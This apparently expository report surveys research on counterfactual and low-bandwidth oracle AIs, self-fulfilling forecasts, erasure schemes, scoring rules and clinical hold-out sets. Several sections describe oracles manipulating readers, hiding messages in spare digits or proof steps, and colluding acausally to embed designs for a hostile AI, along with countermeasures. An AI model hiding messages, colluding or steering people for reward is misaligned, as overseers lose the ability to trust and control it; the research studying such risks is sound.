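Asking for a number is much safer than asking for a text, because a probability averages over many possible worlds while a text has to come from one of them. If a hostile AI controls 0.08% of the possible outcomes and the honest probability of an event is 30%, the AI can only shift the forecast to between 29.98% and 30.06%. Rounding to the nearest percentage point would remove nearly all of that shift, along with the spare digits in which an oracle could hide a message.

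Another entrant tried to extend this protection to texts with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to answers about a database so that no single record can affect them much. The oracle would supply 100 sample texts, and people would see only a noisy summary. If changing one text could alter the probability of any given summary by at most 1%, ten hostile texts could raise it by no more than about 10%. Dai asked whether this would rule out many desirable uses, including all his own entries. The entrant conceded that the noise would completely scramble the texts for anyone who simply wanted to read them.

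Even a mathematical proof that a computer has checked can contain a message, because its author can add unnecessary lemmas and steps in any pattern. One commenter suggested requiring the shortest possible proof, along with a second proof, which nobody would read, that no shorter one exists. This would leave the oracle very little freedom, but proving that a long proof is the shortest could be much harder than finding it.

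Having the oracle choose from a short list also leaves a small risk. cousin_it noted that if one option would prevent a hostile AI from arising, the oracle has an incentive to recommend a different one, so that the AI can arise and give it the maximum reward.

### When someone else sets the label

Dai's list of unsolved problems includes two cases in which the oracle expects an outsider to control its training signal. In one, the oracle comes to believe that it is probably in a simulation, or on a planet that aliens keep as a kind of zoo, and that the keepers will eventually change the label it is scored against. It can't tell whether it is there or on the real Earth, so it gives the same answer in both places. The keepers can therefore choose a label that will help them take over the real Earth when the real oracle predicts it.

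How much this matters again depends on the kind of answer. If the oracle gives the keepers' intervention a probability of *s*, a yes-or-no forecast shifts by at most *s*. If text is scored by exact match, the keepers' version becomes the best answer once *s* is larger than the probability of the most likely human version, which is close to zero for a thousand words. The argument assumes that the oracle can guess what these particular keepers want. If it considers many possible keepers with conflicting plans, it may find no label much more likely than the others.

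In the other case, which is easier to imagine, a hostile party on the real Earth, such as an unfriendly government, gains control of the training data. A government could announce beforehand which answers it will reward after it seizes the oracle, and keep its word to protect its reputation. It wouldn't need to take any view of Nesov's puzzle.

A subtler error arises when the scorer might be destroyed. Dai noted that an oracle asked to predict crimes won't predict any that disable it or its feedback system, because it never receives a score in those cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone attacks the scorer and a 90% chance that an attack succeeds. Among the cases where the scorer survives, about 1.1% include a failed attack, so the oracle reports a 1.1% chance of an attack. Dai thought even this forecast could serve as a warning if people remembered that the attack might be much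 more likely to succeed than predicted.

### Almost predicting a person

Dai's worry about inexact predictions of people applies even when nobody is hostile. An entry he submitted to the contest shows where such errors could do the most damage. In it, an oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine carries out the recommendation faster than the committee could meet. If the oracle's model of the committee is slightly wrong about what its members value, the machine acts on values that nobody holds.

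Erased episodes would eventually expose the error, but perhaps not soon. Suppose the machine makes 100 decisions a day and the imitation departs badly from the committee in one of every 1,000. It then makes a bad decision about every ten days. If each episode has a 1% chance of being erased, only about one bad decision every 1,000 days falls in an erased episode, where the real committee's choice can correct it.

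## 2019–2023: Several oracles answering at once

An erased episode shows what happens without an oracle's advice only if people don't get the same advice elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against the most obvious way to break this condition, which is asking a second oracle after an erasure. Call the two oracles A and B, and their erasure events E₁ and E₂. The user wants to know E(*F* | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. But A is scored whenever E₁ happens, so it reports E(*F* | E₁), which also averages in the worlds where people read B's answer.

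Their toy market shows how much this matters. A company with a baseline of 6 makes 4.2 + 0.6 × forecast once people read the forecast. If the user consults B only after A's answer has vanished, and gives up if B's vanishes too, B reports 6. With an erasure probability of 1%, A expects people to read that 6 in 99% of the cases where it earns a score, and the company then makes 7.8. So A reports

0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8 ≈ 7.78

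If the user would try a third oracle after a second erasure, A's answer rises to 8.86. A user who never gives up always ends up reading a forecast, so every oracle reports 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer.

### The same question in other words

Banning repeat questions doesn't solve this, because people can ask for the same information in a different way. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expected operators to want an answer to everything, and so to rephrase a question or break it into parts. Someone whose profit forecast was erased can ask separately for the company's revenue and costs, then subtract to work out the missing answer.

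If an analyst asks for the same figure in ten separate episodes and one answer is erased, the chance that the other nine are erased too is one in 10¹⁸. In practice, the oracle would always be trained on outcomes from a world where people had already read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke's summed reward scores several questions under one erasure event, which prevents this for questions the analyst plans together. It doesn't cover questions she thinks of later or questions that somebody else asks.

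### Rival firms

In Hudson and Treutlein's main example, which involves no careless user, OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast assumes that nobody will read it but that people will read the other oracle's. If reading one forecast would make it wrong, the other oracle adjusts for that effect, and the first must then adjust in turn. Hudson and Treutlein concluded that the two oracles can settle only on self-fulfilling answers.

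The company rule gives a figure for this. Suppose the two firms erase answers independently, each with a probability of 1%, and that the market reacts to one forecast exactly as it would to two identical ones. When an erasure hides A's forecast, there is a 1% chance that B's is hidden as well and the company makes 6. Otherwise people read B's forecast, and the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 times that figure. Both oracles are in the same position, so both report the same number *p*:

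*p* = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*p*)

This gives 0.406*p* = 4.218, so *p* is about 10.39. A single counterfactual oracle would have reported 6, and an ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy would have reported 10.5. So two firms that each follow the design correctly lose nearly all of its effect.

The result depends on how often the two forecasts disappear together.

| Chance that B's forecast is hidden when A's is | Forecast that both oracles give |
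|---|---|
| 1% (independent erasures) | 10.39 |
| 50% | 7.29 |
| 90% | 6.19 |
| 100% (one shared erasure event) | 6.00 |

If the erasures are independent, making them rarer moves the answer even closer to 10.5, because B's answer is then almost never erased when A's is. An erasure probability of 0.1% gives 10.49.

The assumption about the market also matters. If half of the investors follow each oracle and ignore the other, erasing one oracle's answer leaves half the market without advice, and both oracles report about 7.27. With ten oracles that each have a tenth of the market, the figure is about 9.45. So the problem can arise even when investors don't all read every forecast, and it grows as each oracle's audience becomes a smaller share of the market.

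### How the forecasts climb

Oracles can reach the same outcome without modeling each other. In 2019, a commenter on Dai's restatement of the design pointed out that several teams might each adopt a counterfactual oracle without sharing a source of randomness. Their oracles would then learn from one another's published forecasts.

Suppose A has trained alone and reports 6. A competitor launches B, which trains on episodes where people have usually read A's 6, so it learns to report 7.78. This changes the labels A receives, and A moves to 8.84. B then moves to 9.47, and after eight such moves the forecasts are within 0.1 of 10.39. If each move takes a few years of erased episodes, people may not notice, because each oracle is accurate at every stage in the episodes that are scored.

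Hudson and Treutlein also consider an oracle that predicts a world where it doesn't exist, rather than one where its answer is hidden. On its own, such an oracle reports 6 for this company. If there are two, each predicts a world containing only the other, which would report 6 there, so both say 7.8. Three of them say 8.88 and four say 9.53. In general, *n* of them report

10.5 − 4.5 × 0.6^(*n* − 1)

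so each additional oracle removes 40% of the remaining distance to the self-fulfilling answer, and ten report 10.45. These are the same figures that a publisher would get by repeatedly correcting a single forecast for its own effect.

Even a single counterfactual oracle may have to predict a world that contains another oracle. If someone asks it an important question, that is good evidence that people want an oracle to answer it, and without an oracle they would presumably build one. The first oracle therefore predicts the effect of its replacement's answer, the replacement does the same for its own replacement, and the recursion can continue until it reaches a fixed point.

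*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes an oracle inside such a group as indistinguishable from one that isn't counterfactual. That is close to true of the company, which has only one self-fulfilling answer, but less true of the bank, which has two, 5% and 98%. Suppose the chance of a run is 5% when nobody reads a forecast. If both oracles say 5%, depositors stay calm and both are right. If both say about 97%, each is also right, because when its own forecast goes unread, people still read the other one and panic. An ordinary oracle forecasts the panic because that scores better. Neither counterfactual oracle can cause a panic to improve its score, because nobody reads its forecast in the episodes where it is scored. Which answer they give depends on what each expects of the other, and an oracle that starts from the calm forecast and corrects it step by step will stay there.

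Several oracles therefore bring back the loop, though not the motive. This is still a serious loss. Armstrong valued the unread-world answer partly because its definition contains no loops, and here a bank's survival can again depend on a detail of the forecasting software that nobody deliberately chose.

### Oracles that cooperate without talking

In 2019 Armstrong described a case in which the motive returns. It relies on acausal trade, which the LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* defines as a deal in which two agents each predict what the other wants and do it, even if they can't communicate. The idea came out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. Some decision theorists argue that you should cooperate with an opponent who is similar enough to you,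 because this makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. Caspar Oesterheld notes that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality.

In Armstrong's version, oracles A and B each hide in their answers the design of a hostile AI that will reward the other. A earns no score when people read its answer, so it gains nothing from that answer's effects. But if an erasure hides A's answer while people read B's, they may build the AI that B described. This AI arranges for A to get the highest possible score, provided A's hidden answer contained a design that would reward B. Each oracle thus helps the other in episodes where it can't earn a score itself, and receives help when it can.

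Some invented numbers show when this raises A's score. Suppose an honest forecast scores 0.6 on average and one that carries the message scores 0.5. Suppose also that whenever people read B's message, they build the AI in time, and the AI gives A a score of 1 if A also sent the message and 0 otherwise. With an erasure probability of 1%, A's expected score in its erased episodes is as follows.

| | B is honest | B sends the message |
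|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 0.600 | 0.006 |
| A sends the message | 0.500 | 0.995 |

Armstrong argued that causal decision theory doesn't protect A. He thought two causal oracles wouldn't make the deal with each other. But if B is superrational and commits itself to sending the message, and A can read B's code, then A sends the message too, by ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning, because 0.995 is more than 0.006. The table suggests that his claim about two causal oracles is a little too strong. Each oracle does best by matching the other, whether the other answers honestly or sends the message. With these numbers, A sends the message if it thinks B is more than about 9% likely to send it.

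The example's least plausible assumption is that readers are certain to build the AI. If they would build it only 1% of the time, A would score about 0.594 for honesty and 0.505 for sending the message, even if B cooperated, so A would do better to answer honestly. If including the message loses A 0.1 points, readers would have to comply more than about 9% of the time to make up for it. Hiding a message in a forecast's last few digits loses much less, so it needs much less compliance, but only a long report has room for a detailed message at such a small loss.

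One commenter thought the problem might still appear early. An oracle asked about tomorrow's weather, even if it only suspected that other oracles existed, might try to persuade people to reward every oracle that sent the same kind of message. An oracle that knows little about its situation has more reason to suspect that others exist than one that knows it is alone. Armstrong replied that the message would have to produce a hostile AI before the forecast came due, which he thought unlikely at first.

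Low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn can do something similar without superrationality. The last one to answer can see that the others have supplied most of a dangerous message, and it gains by finishing it. The earlier ones can foresee this, so they gain by starting the message. Such oracles seemed safe to Armstrong if their episodes didn't overlap. He thought the same of oracles that answer simultaneously without seeing one another's answers, as long as they reason either causally or by the rule he proposed as a remedy.

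### An oracle that refuses every deal

Armstrong's remedy was to change how the oracle chooses. The oracle first assumes that it will give a default answer, and that anything copying or predicting its reasoning will expect this. It then works out what the other oracles would do and picks its own best answer, holding their choices fixed. When A reasons this way, it concludes that B will be honest, because B gains nothing by sending a message to an oracle that will give the default. A's best reply is then to be honest too.

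The remedy works only if B can't fake stubbornness. If A believes that B will send the message whatever happens, A does best to send it too, so B has a reason to appear stubborn. Armstrong compares this to a kidnapper who treats killing the hostages as inevitable. A would have to notice that B has no real interest in going ahead alone, and that nobody designed B to be stubborn in order to make A send the message.

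It doesn't restore the unread-world answer either. In the company example, let A's default be 6. A calculates that B would reply with 7.78, so A reports 8.84. If B can foresee this, it reports 9.47. The oracles no longer have a deal, but both forecasts have still moved a long way toward 10.5. Armstrong accepted that, to make the others adjust to it, an oracle of this kind acts on a false picture of them.

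He also warned that this is a poor way to make decisions in general. An agent built on it would betray an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and would want any successor it designed to reason differently. Developers would have to make sure that neither training nor the oracle itself removed this way of reasoning. The oracle also has to know which oracle it is. If it isn't sure, it should choose the policy that would be best for all the oracles it might be, even if it reasons causally. Armstrong suggested telling it which one it is. Ofer, the commenter who had raised the problem of uncertain copies, objected that a distant superintelligence could simulate the oracle being told the same thing. It is also not obvious where to install this belief in an ordinary trained model.

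### Two forecasts that make each other true

Another commenter doubted that decision-making was the central problem. One oracle might predict stock prices and another crop yields, each by simulating the world without itself and reporting the result, with no goal and no view about the other's choices. If both forecasts happen to encode the same hostile AI, then in the crop oracle's simulation people read the stock forecast, the AI escapes, and it manipulates the world's harvests until the yields encode its own program. The crop forecast is therefore correct, and so is the stock forecast, by the same reasoning.

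Neither myopia nor causal reasoning excludes this, because neither oracle is trying to do anything. Such a pair of forecasts would be consistent, but that doesn't make it likely. An oracle that starts from ordinary yields and corrects for ordinary price forecasts has no way to reach it. The forecasts would also have to be very long. A program of one megabyte takes up about 2.4 million decimal digits, or some 600,000 yield figures with four spare digits each, and somebody would have to decode and run it. The example is better taken as a proof that removing the oracles' goals doesn't by itself leave only one possible answer.

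The commenter proposed that each oracle search its simulated world for every computation with the same logical structure as its own, including other oracles' attempts to predict it, and replace the outputs with blanks. He compared this to simulating a world in which every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi gives 7. Textbooks in that world would report a 7 there, and everything else would adjust to match. With its answer blank wherever anyone computes it, the stock oracle is in the same position as if it were the only oracle, and the argument extends to any number of oracles. The proposal needs a definition of when two physical processes count as the same computation, which the commenter admitted might be hard to give. If two firms train different networks that reach the same forecast by different routes, it isn't clear that this search would match them.

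### One draw for everyone

The table of erasures suggests a much simpler remedy: all the oracles that forecast the same thing could share one random draw. When the draw is an erasure, every firm hides its answer. Each oracle then reports 6 for the company, and in the bank example the only consistent forecast is the unread 5%. Training needs no new technique, because each oracle still learns from its own erased episodes, in which nobody now has the forecast.

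The scheme is harder to put into practice than it looks, because one firm that refuses to join can undo it. Suppose companies A and B use the same random draw to decide when their answers go unread, and a third company, C, makes its own draw. When A's and B's answers go unread, people still read C's, and when C's go unread, they still read A's and B's, so all three report 10.39.

Everyone would also have to submit answers before anyone learned the result of the shared draw, as in a sealed-bid auction. If A published its forecast on Monday, everyone would know that the draw hadn't called for an erasure. An oracle answering the same question on Tuesday could then work out that it would never receive a score, and the design would no longer determine how it behaves. After an erasure, they would all have to stay silent until the question was settled, even if that took a year.

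Users lose no more answers in total than before, but they lose them from every firm at the same time. With independent draws, customers of a firm whose answers are withheld can ask a rival, but reading the rival's answers contaminates the training signal, so a working scheme has to remove that option. Asking competitors to withhold their answers together would be odd, and in some markets a day without any forecasts might itself cause alarm.

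Armstrong noted that a single erasure event for the whole world, or a world with just one oracle, would rule out deals only if the oracle was sure that this was the situation. An oracle that has learned from episodes in which its answers really went unread has some protection, because adding a message for imagined partners would make its answer less accurate every time.

### Worlds without oracles

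Instead of arranging for oracles to stay silent, designers could ask the oracle about a world in which no oracles exist. Hudson and Treutlein argue that it must also be a world in which nobody *can* build one, or people there will soon do so. Such a world may be too unlike ours to be useful. They suggest that people there might still produce good research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of very advanced AI, since that world would not need any.

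It is also unclear which forecasters such a world would leave out. Existing programs make self-fulfilling forecasts, and Hudson and Treutlein give the flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices, as an example. People can make them without a machine, as in an asset bubble. Any line between an oracle and an ordinary forecaster will be somewhat arbitrary, and the oracle's answer may depend on where the line is drawn.

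A commenter on their post proposed supposing that the oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers, as if this were a law of nature. People would then have no reason to build a replacement, since it would be just as useless, and the rest of the world could stay much as it is. Another commenter objected that people who got no answer would say "what the heck" and build an oracle that worked. This would be right if only one oracle's answers were unreadable, but the proposal applies to all oracles.

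Nobody can collect examples from either world. Hudson and Treutlein point out that questions can't be picked at random and resolved in a world where oracles are impossible, so there are no labels to train on. They thought such a world was necessary to stop several oracles from settling on self-fulfilling answers, and that nobody knew how to train for it. The shared draw seems slightly more hopeful, because it produces real examples of a world in which people read no oracle's answer to one particular question. That is enough for the company and the bank, but it doesn't affect public forecasts on neighbouring subjects.

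### A dull forecaster as a stand-in

In a third proposal from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the oracle predicts a world where a simple forecaster with a fixed set of probabilities has replaced it, rather than one where nothing has. If this stand-in always repeats last quarter's profit, say 6.5, the oracle forecasts 4.2 + 0.6 × 6.5 = 8.1 for the company. The forecast doesn't depend on itself, so there is only one answer, and all the oracles give it if each assumes that the same stand-in has replaced all of them.

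The forecast is also somewhat more accurate once people read it. Publishing 8.1 leads to a profit of 9.06, an error of 0.96, while publishing 6 leads to 7.8, an error of 1.8. But the choice of stand-in can now matter a great deal. In the bank example, a stand-in fixed at 5% gives a forecast of 5%, while one fixed at 60% gives a forecast of 98% and a bank run. Hudson and Treutlein warn against letting the oracle influence this choice.

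Developers know how to train a single oracle this way by publishing the stand-in's number whenever an erasure hides the oracle's. Armstrong's small simulation in effect did this, since people saw a 0 in place of each hidden answer and the oracle learned to report what follows from a 0. Several firms would again need to share one random draw, so that the stand-in replaced all their oracles at once. Readers would also have to treat the stand-in's number as a real forecast, so they couldn't be told that about one forecast in a hundred is a dummy.

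### Setting the oracles against each other

Hudson (2024) later used a second predictor to remove a lone predictor's incentive to lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* considers someone who asks for a forecast for each action she might take and then chooses the action with the best prospects. Suppose she wants a certain outcome, which has a 50% chance under plan X and 25% under plan Y. Honest forecasts lead her to choose X, which gives the predictor an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If a lone predictor claims that X offers only 20%, she chooses Y, the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56, and the false forecast for X is never tested.

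With two predictors, Hudson gives each its own score minus the other's. If the decision-maker chooses Y, which is easier to predict, both scores rise equally before the subtraction, so the difference stays at zero. The decision-maker also judges each plan by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one predictor understates X and the other is honest, she still chooses X, and the understating predictor's expected score is about 0.22 below the other's. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the plan she would prefer if she knew the true odds, and that among symmetric scoring rules only zero-sum ones like this can guarantee it.

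This method needs no erasures, so she loses no answers and every episode provides a label. It does need a single decision-maker whose options can be listed, so it suits a firm choosing between plans better than a crowd of investors reading a profit forecast.

Hudson tested the zero-sum score in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the models learn from their influence on the simulated user's choice. Without the score, the models became better at predicting whichever action the user took but worse at predicting the actions overall, and the user's gains levelled off early. With it, both accuracy and the user's gains kept rising. Training with the score also removed the manipulation from models that had already learned it. This shows that the incentive to manipulate can be removed in practice in a small setting, where both forecasts came from the same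 network.

The theorem assumes that the predictors know the same things. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson's longer account, gives the example of a rival that knows nothing and rates every outcome equally likely. The rival's score is the same whatever the user chooses, so the better-informed predictor again gains by steering her. Two firms' oracles, trained on different data, would often have this problem. Hudson suggests using copies of one model instead, since they share the same knowledge. But each copy must then treat the other's forecast as fixed, even though it knows the other will reason exactly as it does. If the copies reason in Hofstadter's way instead, they could both mislead the user without communicating. How to train a model to reason causally, and to keep doing so reliably, "remains an open problem".

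## 2018–2026: Answers that stop being true once they are read

The remedies for the problems of using several oracles all try to recover the answer that would be correct if nobody read it. But once people read that answer, they no longer live in the world it describes, so even a perfect answer can mislead them.

### A forecast that prevents itself

Suppose a health ministry asks for the chance of an epidemic this winter. The higher the published figure, the more people get vaccinated, so

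chance of an epidemic = 0.6 − 0.5 × published forecast

Suppose a counterfactual oracle forecasts a 60% chance of an outbreak, which is the chance if nobody sees a forecast. If the ministry publishes that figure, more people get vaccinated and the chance falls to 30%. If it publishes 30% instead, fewer people get vaccinated and the chance rises to 45%. In this example, each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the chance by half a point, so the only forecast that stays true once people read it is 40%, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

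The ministry still needs the 60%, the chance of an epidemic if nobody is warned, to decide whether a vaccination campaign is worth the money. Publishing it also prevents more epidemics than publishing the accurate 40%. But the ministry can't use it to decide how many hospital beds to reserve, because it doesn't account for how people will react. If there were no vaccine and no other way to reduce the risk, the oracle would report the same 60%, and the ministry would need twice as many beds on average.

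The warning may also become less effective over time. If the oracle gives a figure of 60% every winter and epidemics follow only 30% of the time, people who keep count will stop believing the figure. Suppose they learn to replace it with the frequency they observe. That frequency changes with their belief, and the two match only at 40%. Attentive readers therefore reach the self-fulfilling answer on their own, after being misled for some years.

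### What erasure costs

When a forecast is erased, nobody gets the warning, so the chance of an epidemic that winter is 60% instead of 30%. With an erasure probability of 1%, this causes one extra epidemic in about 333 forecasts. Rarer erasures do less harm per forecast but also provide less training data. An oracle that had to learn the 60% from outcomes alone would need about 96 erased forecasts to estimate it with a standard error of five percentage points. Those 96 erasures would lead to about 29 extra epidemics. The erasure probability affects only how long they take to collect. If 100 cities each ask once a year and 1% of forecasts are erased, the oracle gets one label a year on average.

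The labels also arrive late, because no one can score an answer until the outcome is known. Doctors use a model called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's risk of developing cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. If someone hid one of its estimates today, its developers would have to wait ten years to learn how accurate it was, and diets and treatments may be quite different by then.

Having to check answers by machine has other drawbacks. An oracle has an incentive to judge a medical treatment accurately only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. A hospital that asks about 500 treatments a year, with an erasure probability of 1%, would therefore have to try about five treatments a year that nobody has recommended.

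The oracle's answer also depends on how the hospital runs those trials. Suppose a treatment helps 70% of fairly healthy patients but only 40% of all patients. If doctors without advice try it only on the fairly healthy ones, the oracle correctly reports 70%. Doctors who read that figure and give the treatment to everyone will find that it helps only 40%, even though the oracle and its scoring worked as designed.

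### Which questions suffer most

The damage depends on how people react to the answer. The table uses this report's earlier examples and adds a 30% chance of rain for comparison.

| Question | Unread-world answer | Outcome after people read it | Answers that stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| What profit will the company make? | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Will there be a run on the bank? | 5% | 5% | 5% and 98% |
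| Will there be an epidemic? | 60% | 30% | 40% |

Counterfactual oracles are harmless but unnecessary for predicting rain, because an ordinary oracle would give the same answer. They are most useful for the bank, where their answer stays true when people read it, while an ordinary oracle would choose to predict the panic. Their answer for the company is too low, and their answer for the epidemic is twice the real chance.

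Asking a coarser question sometimes helps. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend that low-bandwidth oracles, which choose from a short list that people read, answer questions where reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Suppose the oracle names the company that will make the most profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. If the leader would have made 6 and its nearest rival 4, only naming the leader gives a correct answer, because naming the rival would raise its profit only to 5.2. If the rival would have made 5, naming it would raise its profit to 6.5, so either answer would come true.

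A counterfactual oracle always names the real leader, which stays in the lead after people read the answer, even though its profit changes. Self-defeating forecasts don't stay true in this way. If the oracle names the region most likely to have an epidemic, people there get vaccinated, and the region may no longer be the one most at risk.

### Patients who get no score

Medicine has a similar problem, and statisticians have proposed a remedy much like erasure. A clinical risk score estimates a patient's chance of an illness so that doctors can treat those at high risk. If the treatment works, these patients stay well, and a model retrained on the results will underestimate the risk that similar patients would face without treatment.

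Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues studied this in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (2025), using ASPRE, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. In a deliberately exaggerated example, they suppose that certain women have a 60% risk under ordinary care and a 2% risk if nearly all of them take aspirin. After doctors start using the score and treating these women, a refitted model puts their risk at 2%. Doctors then stop worrying about them, and the risk rises to perhaps 70%. This is higher than the 60% risk without a score, because some of these women used to get aspirin on their doctor's own judgment.

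The proposed remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients who receive ordinary care without a score. Developers retrain the model only on this group, so it estimates the risk patients face when their doctors see no score. Doctors want this estimate because they use it to decide whom to treat. Nobody suspects a simple statistical model of trying to steer doctors, so the hold-out set only has to remove a bias from the data. Erasing an oracle's answers also removes its incentive to steer readers.

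The random group can't be replaced with patients who received a score but no treatment, since their doctors had some reason not to treat them. Even with a random group, doctors who have used the score for years may learn which symptoms it weighs most heavily and apply that to patients without a score. In an earlier draft, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues (2022) suggest having separate doctors treat the two groups. They also consider giving held-out patients a score based only on expert opinion, without telling doctors which kind of score they are seeing. This resembles the dull stand-in forecaster that Hudson and Treutlein proposed for oracles.

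The same draft estimates how large the group should be for a population of five million, with about 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years. The best size was 10,271 of the 400,000 women, or about 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 pre-eclampsia cases expected over the five years. The draft gives two figures for the rate without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%, which would mean 8,800 to 9,400 cases. On these numbers, the held-out women would have roughly 15 to 30 extra cases, while the score would prevent at least 600 among everyone else.

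These are estimates from published figures and synthetic data, and no hospital ran the scheme. A second method put the best group size about 30% higher, at 13,313, but gave almost the same expected number of cases, 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. A group that is too small is usually worse than one that is too large, because a badly trained score harms everyone who receives it. This is a reason to be cautious about making an oracle's erasures as rare as possible.

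The best share of cases to hold out falls as the number of cases grows. If a model's squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training cases, the best hold-out set grows only with the square root of the population. With 100 times as many pregnancies, the hold-out set would be ten times as large, or about 0.26% of the total. An oracle that answers millions of similar questions could manage with a small erasure probability, but one that answers a few unusual questions a year could not.

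### Who goes without

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, write that hold-out sets are not yet standard. They compare three ways to choose the patients:

- **Simple random sampling** gives the most representative data, but doctors withhold useful information from patients who haven't agreed to it.
- **Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random** lets each doctor treat all their patients alike. It also creates a postcode lottery, and a few regions may not represent the country.
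- **Asking for volunteers** respects patients' choices best, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the new model may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer.

In Britain, developers don't necessarily need patients' consent to train a model on their records, and doctors don't need it to use the model. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a score may require consent, because it serves future patients rather than the patient being seen. Consent doesn't excuse serious harm, so some hold-out sets would be wrong even with volunteers.

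Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it is often unethical not to use a hold-out set, because the whole population then gets inaccurate scores. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, and consider the method easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay. Their argument also depends on the score needing an update. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that Scotland kept the same model for its hospital admission score from 2013 to 2023. In a test of that model's successor, a model trained once showed no significant loss of accuracy over the next few years.

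Volunteers would be an even worse choice for a counterfactual oracle. If a company erased answers only for customers who had agreed to it, an oracle that could recognise the other customers would have no incentive to answer them honestly.

### Letting people read the answer

The rival approach is to seek a forecast that stays true after people read it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called forecasts that change what they predict "performative" and studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes that its earlier forecasts affected. Hudson credits Armstrong and O'Rourke with raising this worry for oracles and Perdomo and colleagues with formulating it more rigorously.

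Under some conditions, retraining settles on forecasts that correctly predict their own effect. If the ministry publishes 60% one winter and then each year publishes the chance that the previous forecast produced, the figures are

60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5%, 41.25%, …

and they approach 40%. The distance from 40% halves each time because people react half as strongly as the forecast moves. If they reacted more than one for one, the forecasts would swing further and further from the stable answer. In the pre-eclampsia example they would keep jumping between a figure that reassures doctors and one that alarms them.

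A stable forecast isn't always the most useful one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk of heart disease is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, where doctors treat in proportion to the reported risk. A report of 30% could be stable if it led doctors to treat half of these patients, because the average risk would then be 30%. A report of 50%, the untreated risk, would lead doctors to treat five-sixths of them, and the average risk would fall to about 17%. Reporting the less accurate number saves more lives, as the 60% does in the epidemic.

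A stable forecast is also not the one that an accuracy score rewards most. In the epidemic example, the expected squared error for a published forecast *o* is

0.6 − 1.7*o* + 2*o*²

The expected penalty is lowest when the oracle forecasts 42.5%, but the chance of an epidemic is then 38.75%. An ordinary oracle gives up some accuracy because a slightly higher forecast makes an epidemic less likely and therefore easier to predict. The other scoring rule from the bank example, 2*oF* − *o*², would lead it to publish 30%, when the real chance would be 45%. Both rules reward honest forecasts of rain, but here the first makes the forecast too high and the second makes it too low.

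### Scores for forecasts that change the outcome

Designers of scoring rules have mostly assumed that forecasts do not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy, who in 1956 assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, dropped that assumption and showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome. He constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model that allows audits.

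Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found a more general result for yes-or-no questions in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If the forecast has a bounded influence on the outcome, designers can choose a scoring rule under which the answer with the highest expected score is as close as they like to a self-fulfilling one.

The epidemic shows how this can work. Take the family of rules *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*) from Armstrong and O'Rourke, and let *g*(*o*) = e^(*ko*), a curve that gets steeper as *k* increases. The expected score is then highest at

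*o* = (0.6 − 0.5/*k*) / 1.5

which is 36.7% for *k* = 10 and 39.7% for *k* = 100. The steeper the curve, the more an inaccurate forecast costs compared with what the oracle can gain by moving the outcome.

This precision leaves an oracle with almost no incentive to forecast unlikely events accurately. With *k* = 100, an accurate forecast of 40% scores about ten trillion times as much as an accurate forecast of 10%. The rule also favours high self-fulfilling answers over low ones. Under it, an oracle would choose the 98% forecast for the bank, while under the mirror-image rule, with *g*(*o*) = e^(−*ko*), it would choose 5%. A designer can therefore pick the rule that steers away from a bank run, but must already know that bank runs are bad.

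Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no rule can do the same for questions with more than two possible outcomes. This is a serious limit, since most questions worth asking an oracle have more than two. They found that other definitions of the best answer do lead to self-fulfilling reports. One is stability, which only requires a forecast to be the best response to the outcomes it produces and gives the forecaster no credit for changing them.

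Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. The ministry could ask for the chance of an epidemic with a vaccination campaign and the chance without one. If the forecast affects the epidemic only through the ministry's decision, both figures stay true after the ministry reads them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* studies ways to score such forecasts using both the action taken and the outcome.

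The forecaster can still gain by steering the ministry towards the action with the more predictable result, which is the problem that Hudson's paired predictors address. Hudson also cites a 2011 result by Chen and colleagues, who showed that a decision-maker can get honest conditional forecasts by choosing at random, with some chance of taking every action. This works for much the same reason as erasure, but it leads to occasional bad decisions instead of lost answers. The ministry, for example, would have to accept that a random draw might cancel its campaign.

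### A set of answers instead of one

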